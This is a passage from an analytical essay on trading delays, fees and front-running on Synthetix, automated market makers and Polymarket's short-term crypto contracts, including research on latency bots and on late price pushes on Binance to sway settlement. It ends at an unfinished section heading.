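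For shares, the lag could last all weekend. News on a Saturday may make it clear that a share will open lower on Monday, but the oracle has no new price to post until then, so repricing after three minutes still uses the old price. Synthetix's *SIP-52* proposed waiting for the next price instead of waiting a fixed time.

These measures also hurt honest users, who could not use what they had bought for several minutes and did not know exactly how much of it they would keep. Services that search many platforms for the best price would not send orders through Synthetix, because they need to complete a whole chain of trades in one transaction. Synthetix also raised its swap fees repeatedly in late 2020 to discourage a few soft front-runners, which gave most traders worse prices.

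### Later replacements

Synthetix's *SIP-184* (2021) used a variable fee and required no wait. In its example, the oracle normally posts a new price after a change of 0.2%. If the price changes by more than twice that (0.4%) between two updates, the excess is added to the swap fee. A move from 1,000 to 1,005 dollars, or 0.5%, adds 0.1 percentage points. This addition shrinks by a tenth with each calm update. The fee makes front-running expensive while prices are volatile, but it rises only after the oracle posts a jump, so it does not stop a trader who foresees the first jump.

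For its futures market on Optimism, a faster network built on top of Ethereum, Synthetix had users place orders before they knew the price. At first, an order took the next price the oracle posted. Vuong (2022) pointed out in *SIP-281* that this could take a long time in a calm market, so Synthetix switched to a delay measured in seconds.

To help choose the delay, Synthetix's *SIP-285* (2022) compared changes in ether's price on the exchange Binance with later changes in the price from a new oracle, Pyth. The correlation was strongest at a lag of about three seconds. Pyth's price trailed Binance's by one second and took two more to reach the service where users could fetch it. The proposal suggested a delay of 12 seconds, which would average about six in practice. By July 2023, Synthetix's *SCCP-2026* (2023) was cutting the minimum delay for ether and bitcoin from two seconds to one.

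Kraken fixes an order's terms when its hold begins, whereas Synthetix took the price from the end of the delay.

### When a longer gap makes prices staler

Many blockchain markets have no oracle. In an automated market maker, a pool holds two assets, such as ether and dollars, and a formula sets the price from the amount of each. The price changes only when somebody trades. If ether rises on other exchanges, the pool sells it below the market price until arbitrageurs have bought enough to bring the pool's price up to the market price. Their profit is a loss to the people who supplied the pool's assets.

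Arbitrageurs can watch outside prices continuously, but they can trade with the pool only when the blockchain adds a block, which on Ethereum happens every 12 seconds. This is a minimum gap between trades that applies to everyone at once. Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, calculated how it affects arbitrage profits. For the most common type of pool, which keeps the product of the two amounts constant, the result is approximately

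$$\text{profit per day}=\frac{\sigma^2}{8}\,V\times\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}}}$$

V is the value of the pool, σ the daily volatility of the price, γ the pool's trading fee and Δt the average time between blocks, in days. The last fraction, which grows with Δt, is the share of blocks in which an arbitrageur can profit after the fee.

For a pool worth 1 million dollars, with a volatility of 5% and a fee of 0.3%, the formula gives these results:

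| Time between blocks | Blocks with a profitable trade | Arbitrage profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 0.9% | 3 dollars |
| 12 seconds | 12% | 38 dollars |
| 2 minutes | 31% | 95 dollars |

Without a fee, arbitrageurs would make about 312 dollars a day at any of these speeds. Their profit from each block would be proportional to the square of the price change since the previous block. If blocks are ten times as far apart, that square is ten times as large on average, but there are only a tenth as many blocks. With a fee, their profit depends on the speed, because they gain only from the part of a price move that exceeds the fee. When blocks are frequent, arbitrageurs correct the pool's price before the move goes much beyond the fee. Most of the 312 dollars then goes back to the pool's suppliers as fees, about 274 dollars a day with 12-second blocks.

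A longer gap hurts the pool's suppliers because an arbitrageur can watch the outside price for the whole gap and then trade at the price from before it. On Synthetix, a longer waiting period protected the stakers, because traders had to commit before the wait and got the price from after it.

The formula assumes that blocks arrive at random intervals. Nezlobin and Tassy (2025), in *Loss-Versus-Rebalancing under Deterministic and Generalized block-times*, found that evenly spaced blocks reduce arbitrage losses by up to 17.4%. In the example with 12-second blocks, they would reduce the loss by about 16%, to 32 dollars a day. Nezlobin and Tassy also proved that, when blocks are frequent, no other pattern with the same average gap leads to lower losses.

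Faster blocks help less when prices jump. Bundi (2026), in *Optimal Block Time for AMM Liquidity Providers under Jump-Diffusion Prices*, added jumps to the model and fitted it to ether's price from 2020 to 2026. With 12-second blocks, a pool with a 0.05% fee would lose 4.71% of its value a year to arbitrageurs. Two-second blocks would reduce the loss to 3.12%, but no block time could bring it below 1.25%, because a sudden jump leaves the pool's price equally wrong however soon the next block comes. Repricing would still take back a trader's gain from a jump, just as it does from a gradual rise, provided the oracle reported the whole jump before the waiting period ended.

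## Polymarket: bots, fees and a changing delay

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs. Its traders set prices by posting offers in an order book, whereas Synthetix took its prices from an oracle. These offers go stale fastest in contracts on a cryptocurrency's price over the next few minutes, because every move in that price changes the odds of a payout.

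### Betting on the next few minutes

The shortest contracts cover windows of five or fifteen minutes. An "up" contract pays 1 dollar if the cryptocurrency's price at the end of the window is at least as high as at the start, and a "down" contract pays 1 dollar if it isn't. When up contracts trade at 60 cents, the implied chance of a rise is 60%. Trading in fifteen-minute bitcoin contracts began on 9 October 2025, and in five-minute ones on 12 February 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).

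The price that moves first is the one on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Polymarket settles the contracts on a price from Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges. Dai and colleagues found that Binance's bitcoin price was usually within about 0.025% of the Chainlink price. Even so, Binance's price finished on the same side of the starting price as the official result in only about 85% of five-minute windows.

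Suppose that bitcoin's volatility is 50% a year, half of a fifteen-minute window has passed, and the price is where it started. An up contract is then worth 50 cents. If bitcoin now rises by 0.05% on Binance, the contract is worth about 60 cents, because a typical move over the remaining seven and a half minutes is only about 0.19%. A bot that buys at an old offer of 51 cents and sells at 60 once the makers have updated their quotes gains 9 cents. With one minute left, the same rise would raise the contract's value to about 77 cents.

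*Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) describes bots that did this in the fifteen-minute markets. They bought when the odds were near even and sold moments later, so they didn't need to know how the window would end. One account made thousands of such trades in a month and almost always won. People trading by hand had little chance of doing the same. Polymarket warns that the live prices on its own pages can be a few seconds late, as Bloomberg reported in March 2026.

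### How much of the trading is automated

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so anyone can count them by account. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) counts the trades made from 15 February to 15 March 2026. It includes only takers' accounts and classifies as a bot any account that made at least 1,000 trades on at least ten different days.

| Length of contract | Bots' share of volume |
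|---|---|
| Five minutes | 55% |
| Fifteen minutes | 62% |
| One hour | 45% |
| Four hours or more | 31% |

In the five-minute markets, 6,189 bot accounts made 56 million trades, or about 9,000 each, while 43,898 casual accounts made fewer than four each. The bots' trades averaged $6 or $7. Armani suggests that bots had a larger share of the fifteen-minute markets because their owners had months to refine their strategies there, whereas the five-minute markets were new.

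Bots' true share may be higher, because another 40% of five-minute volume came from accounts that made at least 100 trades but didn't meet the threshold for bots. Some of these accounts were probably automated too. But some bots may be following trends or hedging positions elsewhere rather than exploiting a lag, and the counts don't distinguish between these strategies.

### Fees that peak at even odds

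Polymarket charged no trading fees until January 2026. According to its *Predictions Changelog* (2026), takers in the fifteen-minute markets have paid a fee since 5 January, and the five-minute markets had one from their launch. The fee was highest at even odds, when a contract costs 50 cents. The changelog lists the fee at that price as 1.56%, while Chepkova gives about 3.15%. The two figures would roughly agree if Polymarket's were a percentage of the 1-dollar payout.

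The company presented the fee as a way to pay makers. It promised markets that would be "deeper, tighter, and easier to trade" in documentation quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets*. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket quietly introduces taker fees on 15-minute crypto markets* reported that makers would receive all the money. That arrangement did not last, and Armani estimates that makers received only 20–25% of the $23.7 million that Polymarket collected in fees by the end of March, including fees on some sports and other markets.

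Chepkova sees the fee mainly as a measure against bots, and argues that it exceeded their typical profit per trade. Whether it did depends on how far the leader had moved. PolySimulator's *Slippage Protection*, the documentation of a service that copies Polymarket's fees, gives the formula in use by mid-2026:

$$\text{fee}=C\times r\times p\,(1-p)$$

C is the number of contracts, p is the price in dollars, and r is the rate, which was 7% for cryptocurrencies. The fee is 1.75 cents per contract at even odds and 0.63 cents at a price of 90 cents. The bot that bought at 51 cents and sold at 60 would have paid about 3.4 cents in fees on the two trades and kept 5.6 cents. If bitcoin had risen by only 0.01%, the contract would have been worth about 52 cents, and fees would have turned the bot's 1-cent gain into a 2.5-cent loss. In this example the bot needs a rise of about 0.02% to break even,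 so the fee makes smaller moves unprofitable.

A bot that holds the contract until the window closes pays the fee only once, but it risks losing the whole purchase price. Since 20 November 2026, the highest fee rate in any category has been 5% (Polymarket, 2026). If the formula is still the same, the largest fee would be 1.25 cents.

### Five settings in ten months

Polymarket has also delayed takers' orders and changed the delay several times. Makers can post and withdraw offers without a delay. The changelog covers the August and September 2026 changes, and press reports cover the earlier ones.

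| Start | Delay on takers | Other changes around that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 500 milliseconds, on fifteen-minute and hourly contracts | |
| Mid-February 2026 | None | Launch of five-minute contracts, 12 February |
| 25 February | 250 milliseconds, also on five-minute contracts | Fees on all new cryptocurrency markets, from 6 March |
| 5 June | 250 milliseconds, and takers can no longer cancel | Higher limit on orders per second, 1 June |
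| 17 August | 50 milliseconds | Settlement on an average price, 7 August |
| 4 September | 150 milliseconds | |

Polymarket removed the first delay without announcing it. Bloomberg reported that traders noticed the change themselves, that a staff member apologized in the company's chat room for not telling them sooner, and that the company didn't answer questions about its reasons. The changelog doesn't include a reason for the cut in August or the increase in September. *Maker Protection* says Kraken uses a similar delay to let makers react to new information before a taker can trade against them. Polymarket may have had the same purpose, but then it is hard to see why it removed the delay altogether for more than a week.

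Traders disagreed about whom the half-second delay had helped. *Polymarket ends trading loophole for bitcoin quants* (2026), an article from the news site Protos, quotes one who called it "basically free money" for makers, who had plenty of time to update their offers. Another expected speed to decide everything from now on.

The Protos article also calculates that the delay had limited takers to 600 trades in a five-minute window, one every half-second. This confuses a reaction delay with a waiting time, because a taker could send any number of orders during the half-second. (According to Bloomberg, the first delay never applied to five-minute contracts anyway.)

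The closest thing to a waiting time on Polymarket is its limit on how many orders a program can send. Averaged over ten minutes, that limit was five orders per second in May 2025, 80 in April 2026 and 200 from June 2026. At the June limit, a bot can send an order every five milliseconds on average, so the limit hardly restricts a bot that trades only when prices on Binance move sharply.

### The value of being able to cancel

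Until June, a taker could withdraw an order during the delay. That option was worth money even to a bot that could not predict prices.

Suppose a bot sends an order to buy at 50 cents, and by the end of the 250-millisecond delay the contract will be worth either 54 or 46 cents, with equal probability. If the bot can't cancel, it breaks even on average before fees and loses 1.75 cents after them. If it can cancel, it watches Binance during the delay and withdraws the order whenever the price falls. It then buys only contracts worth 54 cents, which earns it 2.25 cents after the fee half of the time, or an average of 1.125 cents per order.

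The bot profits at the maker's expense, so this works only if the maker leaves the offer in place until the delay ends. A fast maker would see the same rise on Binance and withdraw the offer. But a slow maker is worse off than with no delay, because without the delay the bot would have had to decide before it knew which way the price would go.

From 5 June, Polymarket rejected requests to cancel an order during the delay. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) explains the rule as a measure against bots that sent and cancelled orders to find out how much other traders were offering. It also reports that traders can't cancel indirectly by dropping the connection or using the same money for another order. Using the money elsewhere would otherwise work because Polymarket checks the trader's balance again after the delay and rejects the order if there isn't enough.

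As on Kraken, the maker can still withdraw while the taker waits, and the taker's main protection is a price limit, which every order on Polymarket carries. According to Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle*, if the offer that the taker wanted has gone by the end of the delay, Polymarket may place the taker's order in the book, where it waits for someone to accept it. A bot that was trying to exploit a stale offer could then have its own order become stale. The bot can avoid this by using a type of order that cancels whatever it can't buy immediately.

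Some traders have alleged that bots found a similar option at a later stage, between matching and settlement. Polymarket matches orders on its own computers but settles trades on a blockchain, and a trade that fails to settle doesn't happen. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Traders Allege Settlement Exploit Targeting Liquidity Providers* reports claims that bots watched for matches they no longer wanted and backed out before settlement. A delay before matching would not prevent that. DeFi Rate found no technical explanation from Polymarket, so these remain allegations.

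### OpenMarket: how long the odds lag

The most detailed public measurement of the lag comes from *OpenMarket* (Young, 2026), which describes a program built to profit from the lag by trading the fifteen-minute bitcoin contracts using Binance prices. The program never found a profitable strategy, and Young published the data instead. They contain 727 million records, mostly changes in Polymarket's order books and trades on Binance, from 54 days between 12 February and 15 May 2026.

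To measure the lag, Young found 15,148 moments when bitcoin's price on Binance moved by at least 0.05% within one second. For each, Young searched the next two seconds for the first change of at least one cent in the same direction in the best posted bid for up contracts. Such a change occurred in 4,272 cases, after a median of 347 milliseconds.

In the other 72% of cases, no matching change appeared within two seconds, so the median describes only the cases in which the odds responded quickly. One likely reason for the missing responses is that a contract almost certain to win or lose hardly reacts to a small move in bitcoin. The median also measures only the first step of the response. In the example above, a 0.05% rise should move the odds by ten cents, and that full adjustment could take longer. Because Young followed the bids, the median doesn't show how soon after a rise the old offers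 to sell disappeared, and those are the offers a bot would want to accept.

Young also reports a much smaller figure, a median lag of 16 milliseconds. This comes from pairing each change on Polymarket with the closest Binance record in time, up to 750 milliseconds before or after, and subtracting one timestamp from the other. The median is based on nearly three million pairs, but there are two reasons not to read it as a reaction time.

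The two timestamps come from different clocks. Binance messages reached Young's computer at least 99 milliseconds after the time stamped on them, and Polymarket messages at least 7 milliseconds after. The 99 milliseconds could all be travel time, or the message could have taken 50 milliseconds to arrive and Binance's clock could be 49 milliseconds behind. Someone with a single computer can't tell which. The minimum delays barely changed from day to day, so the clocks did not drift by more than about six milliseconds relative to each other, but a constant error of up to about 99 milliseconds in either direction is still possible. The true median could lie anywhere between −83 and 115 milliseconds, and a negative value would mean that Polymarket moved first.

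The pairing rule also pulls the result towards zero. Binance records are so frequent that one of them is usually close in time to any change on Polymarket, whether or not it caused the change. Young says the pairs show only differences in timing, not which market incorporates news first.

The 347-millisecond figure avoids the clock problem, because Young's computer timed both events with its own clock as the messages arrived. A trader in the same place would have seen the same lag. If the Binance messages did take longer to travel, a trader closer to Binance would have had more time.

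### A model that could not beat the odds

Young then tested whether a learned agent, one trained on data, could use this information. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Its 43 inputs included recent price changes on Binance, their volatility, and the balance of buying and selling offers on Polymarket. Young repeatedly trained it on earlier contracts and tested it on later ones, producing about 356,000 forecasts of whether bitcoin would finish higher.

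The model's forecasts were compared with Polymarket's odds at the same moment. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The market scored 0.163 and the model 0.165. The model's probabilities were also less reliable, differing from the actual frequencies by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the market.

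When Young included contracts on which the model had been trained, it ranked the outcomes slightly better than the market did. An advantage that large would arise by chance only one time in a thousand, according to a statistical test. A developer who had checked the model only on its training data would have had good statistical grounds to start trading, but the advantage disappeared on new contracts.

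In a simulation, the program bought whenever the model's forecast implied a profit. With an assumed fee of 1% and another 0.5% for worse prices than expected, it lost an average of 11.6% of the stake per attempted trade. That is several times the assumed costs, so costs alone don't explain the loss. A program that trades when it disagrees with the market will often trade because its forecast is wrong. The scoring may also have exaggerated the loss. As Young describes it, a losing trade costs the whole stake, while a winning one earns the payout minus the purchase price. It is not clear that both are on the same scale, so the simulated loss is weaker evidence than the forecasts.

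The odds followed Binance's price with a measurable lag, but a model that had Binance's prices still could not forecast better than the odds. Both results can be true because the lag rarely matters. Binance's price made about 270 large moves a day. If each move left the odds stale for 347 milliseconds, they were stale for about 94 seconds a day, or 0.1% of the time. For the rest of the day, the odds already reflected what the model could learn from Binance.

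For the same reason, the null result doesn't rule out a profit in those 94 seconds. Young's model forecast how each window would end, whereas the bots that Chepkova describes bought and then sold within moments. To copy them, a program would have to wait for a large move and reach a stale offer before anyone else did. The test on recorded data shows that no good general forecast was available from these inputs, but it doesn't measure what the fastest bots earned.

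### Does the delay match the lag?

In the earlier example of a lag-following agent, a reaction delay gradually reduced the gain from each trade. On Polymarket, it mostly affects whether the trade happens. The bot gets the full gain from the move so far if the stale offer is still there when the delay ends, and nothing if the maker has withdrawn it.

The original delay of 500 milliseconds was longer than the median response time of 347 milliseconds, so most makers would have had time to withdraw their offers. The later delays of 250, 50 and 150 milliseconds were all shorter than the median, so a bot that reacted to Binance almost immediately could still have reached many offers before the odds moved.

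But the 347 milliseconds may itself depend on the delay. Odds change when makers revise their offers, and also when takers buy up the old ones. From 25 February, which covers most of the period Young recorded, a taker's order couldn't take effect for 250 milliseconds. Some of the measured responses may have been takers' orders taking effect just after that. Makers may also have reacted more slowly because the delay allowed them to. Young gives a single median for the whole period, so it can't show what happened when the delay changed.

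The effect on trading is also unclear. Weekly volume in the fifteen-minute markets fell by 45%, from 260 million to 143 million dollars, just after Polymarket removed the first delay. Bloomberg reported the two events together, but Armani attributes much of the fall to traders moving to the new five-minute contracts, which reached 258 million dollars that same week. The effect of the August cut to 50 milliseconds is hard to isolate because Polymarket had lengthened the averaging period for settlement in the five-minute markets only three days earlier.

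*Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* studied delays on Betfair after the exchange had used them for more than a decade, whereas Polymarket changed the length of its delay four times in seven months. The increase from 50 to 150 milliseconds on 4 September would be the easiest change to study, because the changelog records no new fee or settlement rule for these contracts around that date, but OpenMarket's data end in May.

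## Polymarket: moving the leading price against those who follow it

Bots on Polymarket profit by watching prices on Binance. A trader with enough money can move a price on Binance at the expense of everyone who relies on it. In January 2026 someone appears to have done this to bots that traded contracts on XRP, a smaller cryptocurrency than bitcoin. Later research found signs of the same practice in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts.

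### The XRP trade of 17 January

*Prediction Markets Face a Pricing Infrastructure Problem*, by McCarthy, gives the fullest signed account. On a Saturday, a trader bought "up" contracts in a fifteen-minute XRP window. Although XRP was 0.3% below its starting price, the trader kept buying until the contracts cost 70 cents. Two minutes before the window closed, somebody bought $1 million of XRP on Binance. The price rose by about 0.5%, to above its starting level, and the trader's 77,000 contracts paid $1 each.

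The trader bought many of the contracts from market-making bots. If XRP's volatility is 80% a year and five minutes remain, a price 0.3% below the starting price leaves only about an 11% chance of an "up" result. A bot that sold an "up" contract at 70 cents would therefore have had an expected profit of about 59 cents. MEXC's *Trader wins $233K betting on XRP’s 5% drop on Polymarket* reports that the bots kept selling as the contracts became more expensive, though its headline wrongly describes the bet as one on a fall in price. Some owners switched their bots off in time, but others lost their whole balance.

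Most reports put the trader's profit at $233,000, which is more than one window could have produced. MEXC's *Polymarket Trader Earns $233K From XRP Markets After Outsmarting Trading Bots* (2026) gives an average purchase price of 48 cents, so 77,000 contracts cost about $37,000 and made a profit of about $40,000. The article also reports that the trader repeated the strategy in several markets that weekend, which would explain the larger total.

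CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity* places the trade late on Saturday night but gives the window as 12:45 to 1:00 p.m. in New York. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, since it was then after 11 p.m. in India. The details come from a single source, PredictTrader.

Anyone can check the purchases and the payout on the blockchain. But Binance doesn't publish its customers' names, so the trader's link to the purchase there remains an allegation, though the timing and size of that purchase make it plausible.

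McCarthy blames contracts that settle on one exchange's price. McCarthy's employer, Kaiko, sells benchmarks that combine prices from several exchanges. But a later fifteen-minute XRP contract already settles on Chainlink's combined price, according to the rules shown on the data site Struct. Buying on one large exchange can move a combined price too, because arbitrageurs quickly spread the change to other exchanges.

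### Was it a money pump?

The scheme was not a money pump in the strict sense, because the bots' loss was not certain. Other traders could have sold XRP in the last two minutes, or bad news could have arrived.

Suppose buying the XRP and selling it again cost the trader 0.5%, or $5,000. A successful push earned about $35,000 in the window described above, and a failed one lost about $42,000, so the trader needed to succeed more than about 55% of the time to profit on average. If the push was reliable enough, it was a statistical arbitrage against the bots. The bots lost partly because they did not know the trader's plan, so the loss alone doesn't show that they were irrational.

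In the abstract pump cycle, the adversary moves the leader first and the agent reacts, but here the bots reacted to a real fall in XRP, and the adversary pushed the price after they had sold. A bot that had checked the price a second time before selling would have seen the same fall and sold anyway.

### A model of the push

Dai and colleagues modeled such a trade and then looked for it in Polymarket's bitcoin contracts. In the model, an asset is worth either 1 more or 1 less than its starting price, with equal probability. Some traders know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. The market maker can't tell them apart, so it sets each price to the asset's average value given the orders so far.

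Suppose 30% of ordinary orders come from informed traders. A sale then lowers the price by 0.3, and a purchase after it returns the price to its starting value. An "up" contract pays 1 if the final price, plus a random error of at most 0.1 in either direction, is above the starting price.

A manipulator first buys the contract. If the next order in the asset is a purchase, the contract will pay anyway and the manipulator does nothing more. If it is a sale, the manipulator buys the asset just before settlement. The manipulator loses money on the asset, paying close to the starting price for something worth 0.3 less on average, but the purchase gives the contract a good chance of paying.

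The market maker knows that some late purchases are pushes, so it raises the price less in response. If the manipulator took part too often, the pushes would stop working. With the values above, the formulas of Dai and colleagues imply that the manipulator does best by taking part in about 4% of contracts. At that rate, a sale and a purchase leave the price 0.026 below where it started, and the contract pays 37% of the time after those two trades instead of 50%.

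An ordinary buyer still pays 50 cents for the contract, but the chance that it pays 1 dollar falls from 50% to 47%. Averaged over ordinary buyers and the manipulator, the contract is worth about 48 cents. Its market maker can't lower the price to that level, because "Down" contracts would have to cost 48 cents too, and anyone could buy one of each for 96 cents and collect a dollar. So in this example the contract's market maker keeps about 73% of what ordinary buyers lose. Another 20% covers the cost of the pushes, and only 7% is the manipulator's profit.

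In the model, the asset's price also contains less information at settlement, because some purchases have nothing to do with the asset's value. Market makers in the asset also offer better terms, because a late purchase is less likely to come from someone who knows more than they do.

### Before and after the five-minute contract

Dai and colleagues compared the first eight weeks of the five-minute bitcoin contract, starting in February 2026, with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket had any contracts of this kind. They divided each five-minute period into 30 ten-second intervals and measured the difference between takers' purchases and sales on Binance in each one.

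In 2025 the last ten seconds looked like the rest of the period. After the launch, the imbalance in those seconds was 50% larger relative to the rest. Price changes were 15% larger, and market makers on Binance offered 5% more near the current price.

A launch can coincide with other changes, so Dai and colleagues also compared windows within the eight weeks. A push is most useful when the result is still open, as it was in the roughly 6% of windows where the "up" contract cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. The final rise in the imbalance was 3.9 times as large in these windows as in the others.

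In the close windows, about a quarter of the price change in the last ten seconds also reversed in the next ten, compared with a tenth in the other windows and no detectable reversal in 2025. News would normally have a lasting effect, so the reversal suggests trades made for another reason. But the reversal was only partial, so news or ordinary trading may account for much of the movement.

Market makers on Binance offered about 19% more in the final seconds of close windows than in other windows, as the model would suggest, while those on Polymarket offered 64% less. A Polymarket maker who sells an "up" contract just before somebody pushes bitcoin up is likely to lose the bet.

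A small push to the price of bitcoin could change many contracts' results, because the typical price change over five minutes was only 0.066%. Moving bitcoin may therefore be worth the expense even for such small contracts. In a typical window, about 105,000 contracts traded, while traders on Binance exchanged 3.15 million dollars' worth of bitcoin.

### Finding the pushes

Dai and colleagues looked for individual pushes by dividing the imbalance in the last ten seconds of each window by the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in that window. They labelled the top tenth of windows by this ratio, 1,613 in all, as manipulated. The measure doesn't use the contract's price or result.

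The final imbalance in these windows averaged $1.7 million, compared with $18,000 in a typical earlier interval. These windows were more common when trading was thin. Weekends accounted for 44% of the labelled windows and 27% of the others.

The side that the final trades favoured often won against the odds. When Polymarket's traders gave one side a chance of at least 90% ten seconds before the end, the other side won 1% of ordinary windows, but 34% of labelled windows in which the burst of trading favoured it. This shows that late trading changed results, but not that the traders intended it to, since any large enough order can move the price across the line.

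### Who gained and who lost

The blockchain also shows how much each wallet gained or lost on the contracts. Dai and colleagues counted a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five labelled windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. They classed wallets as market makers if they traded often, mostly through posted offers, and kept little exposure to the result. They labelled all other wallets "retail/other".

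| Group | Wallets | Result in labelled windows | Result in other windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Retail/other | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The retail group lost $4,715 per labelled window, about 21 times as much as in an ordinary one. This group probably includes some bots, since a program that regularly bets on the result doesn't count as a market maker here. Market makers, unlike the bots in the XRP episode, were not the main victims. They had withdrawn many of their offers by the time a push was likely, and they earned far more in ordinary windows than they lost in labelled ones.

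The $8.2 million does not account for trading fees or the cost of moving bitcoin's price on Binance. The manipulators gained an average of $5,096 per labelled window. If buying and reselling $1.7 million of bitcoin cost 0.3%, the cost would have used up that gain.

Profit is also weak evidence of manipulation. Someone who bets $1,000 at even odds in each of five labelled windows has a 19% chance of winning at least four, which would put them at least $3,000 ahead and class them as a manipulator. Such a trader would also tend to break even elsewhere, as the manipulators did. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that luck or other information could produce such profits. They tried twenty combinations of the two thresholds, and the group's gains ranged from $4.1 million to $10 million, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. But every combination still selects wallets by their profits.

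The data don't link these wallets to Binance accounts. Some may belong to people who pushed the price, and others to people who expected a push or happened to be on the right side.

### Could the trades have been hedges?

Market makers on Polymarket might buy bitcoin simply to hedge. If they have sold many "up" contracts, they lose money when bitcoin rises, and buying some bitcoin would offset that loss. Their purchases could then move the price at settlement even if the market makers didn't intend it.

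Dai and colleagues reply that a nearly certain contract barely reacts to bitcoin's price, so its seller has little to hedge. But late trading often reversed such contracts. The argument is strongest at odds near 99%. At 90%, a contract is still almost half as sensitive to bitcoin's price as at even odds, under the usual model of random prices.

The timing also doesn't fit an ordinary hedge. In windows with an upward push, the market makers' exposure grew steadily, but there was almost no net buying on Binance until the final minute. A market maker might still have delayed hedging until the end, when the risk is greatest.

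Together, the market makers were short about 1,350 contracts when the last ten seconds began. They could lose at most about $1,350 on these, so no sensible hedge would require buying $1.7 million of bitcoin.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

The main recommendation in the first version of the study was to make the windows longer, the news site Unchained reported in July 2026. Over a longer window, bitcoin usually moves further from its starting price, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the result. In the model, with the same values as before, a push can change the result in 50% of windows after one round of ordinary trading, 26% after five and 10% after fifteen.

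The fifteen-minute bitcoin contract, which settles at every third five-minute mark, had traded for four months before the five-minute one began. Some trading programs act on the quarter-hour regardless of the contract, so Dai and colleagues compared the quarter-hour marks with the other five-minute marks and subtracted the difference from before the contract's launch. The contract increased the final imbalance by only 7%, with no detectable effect on price changes and no reversal. The fifteen-minute contract was then the most heavily traded of its kind, so a lack of money at stake doesn't explain these results.

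The rarity of close finishes can't fully explain it either. In the model, the manipulator still pushes whenever a push would matter. But in the 229 fifteen-minute windows near even odds, the final rise in the imbalance was only about 27% greater than in the others. In the later five-minute windows it was almost four times as great.

The difference may partly reflect when the data were collected. In 132 windows after February, the fifteen-minute contract was near even odds at the close but the five-minute contract was not. The final rise in the imbalance was about three times as large in these windows as when neither contract was near even odds, and more of the price change reversed. The sample is small, but it suggests that traders also pushed the fifteen-minute contract once the practice had spread. The XRP trade also took place in a fifteen-minute window. Close finishes are rarer over a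 longer horizon, but traders can still push the contracts that are near even odds at the end.

### Settling on an average

On 7 August 2026, Polymarket instead replaced the single prices at the start and end of each window with time-weighted averages, which count each price in proportion to how long it lasted. For five-minute contracts, Polymarket first averaged over 30 seconds, then extended this to 60 seconds on 14 August. McCarthy had suggested such an average after the XRP episode.

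If P is bitcoin's price and the window ends at time T (in seconds), the settlement price is

$$\bar P=\frac{1}{60}\int_{T-60}^{T}P_t\,dt$$

Suppose a push raises the price by δ for the last ten seconds. The first 50 seconds of the average stay the same, so the settlement price changes by

$$\Delta\bar P=\frac{50\times 0+10\times\delta}{60}=\frac{\delta}{6}$$

A push that raises the price of bitcoin by 0.06% therefore raises the settlement price by only 0.01%. To raise the settlement price by 0.06%, the trader would have to raise the price of bitcoin by 0.36%. If the price rises in proportion to the amount bought, the trader must buy six times as much bitcoin and overpay six times as much for each unit, so the push costs about 36 times as much.

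A trader could instead push the price up at the start of the final minute, but it would have to stay up for the whole minute. That might require further purchases as other people sold, and bitcoin would have longer to move for other reasons.

Averaging also makes most results clear earlier. Ten seconds before a window ends, five-sixths of the average is already fixed. If bitcoin's price moves at random, the remaining uncertainty about the settlement price is about a tenth of what it would be with a single closing price. The share of windows still close to even odds at that point fell by a similar factor, from 4% to 0.4%.

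Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second average. The final imbalance on Binance, relative to the rest of the period, was 30% larger than in 2025 before the change and 13% larger after it. After the change, price changes in the last ten seconds were no larger than in 2025, and the extra imbalance in close windows disappeared. The next table shows how often the less likely side won, with and without a burst of late trading in its favour. It uses the odds ten seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before the end under the new one.

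| Chance of the favourite, according to Polymarket | Old rule, late burst | Old rule, ordinary windows | 60-second average, late burst | 60-second average, ordinary windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66% | 40% | 24% | 46% |
| 60–70% | 59% | 32% | 16% | 33% |
| 70–80% | 49% | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| 80–90% | 49% | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 90–100% | 27% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

With the average, a late burst of trading no longer helped the side it favoured.

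Profits fell too. Under the same rule as before, 921 wallets counted as manipulators in the 79 days before the change, and they made $7.4 million in labelled windows. In the 79 days after it, the same wallets made $8,000 in such windows. This comparison exaggerates the effect because Dai and colleagues picked wallets that did well in the first period, so lucky ones would have done worse in the second even without the change. Only 323 of the wallets still traded in the second period.

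Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how much profit can appear just from selecting wallets that did well. To look for traders who had adapted by spreading a push over the whole minute, they labelled the tenth of windows with the largest imbalance over that minute. Choosing wallets by their profits in these windows yielded 184 "manipulators" with gains of $1.1 million. These wallets won about as often in other windows, so the test found no sign that they profited from pushes. Their gains were far below the earlier $7.4 million, and trading in the contract had shrunk by only about a third, too little to explain the difference, so most of the earlier profit was probably not luck.

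The labelling of windows as manipulated is similarly uncertain. After the average was introduced, 6.2% of windows still had a late burst large enough to count as manipulated under the original threshold, compared with 10.3% just before the change. Perhaps more than half of the windows labelled as manipulated before the change contained only large ordinary orders.

### Why slower trading would not have the same effect

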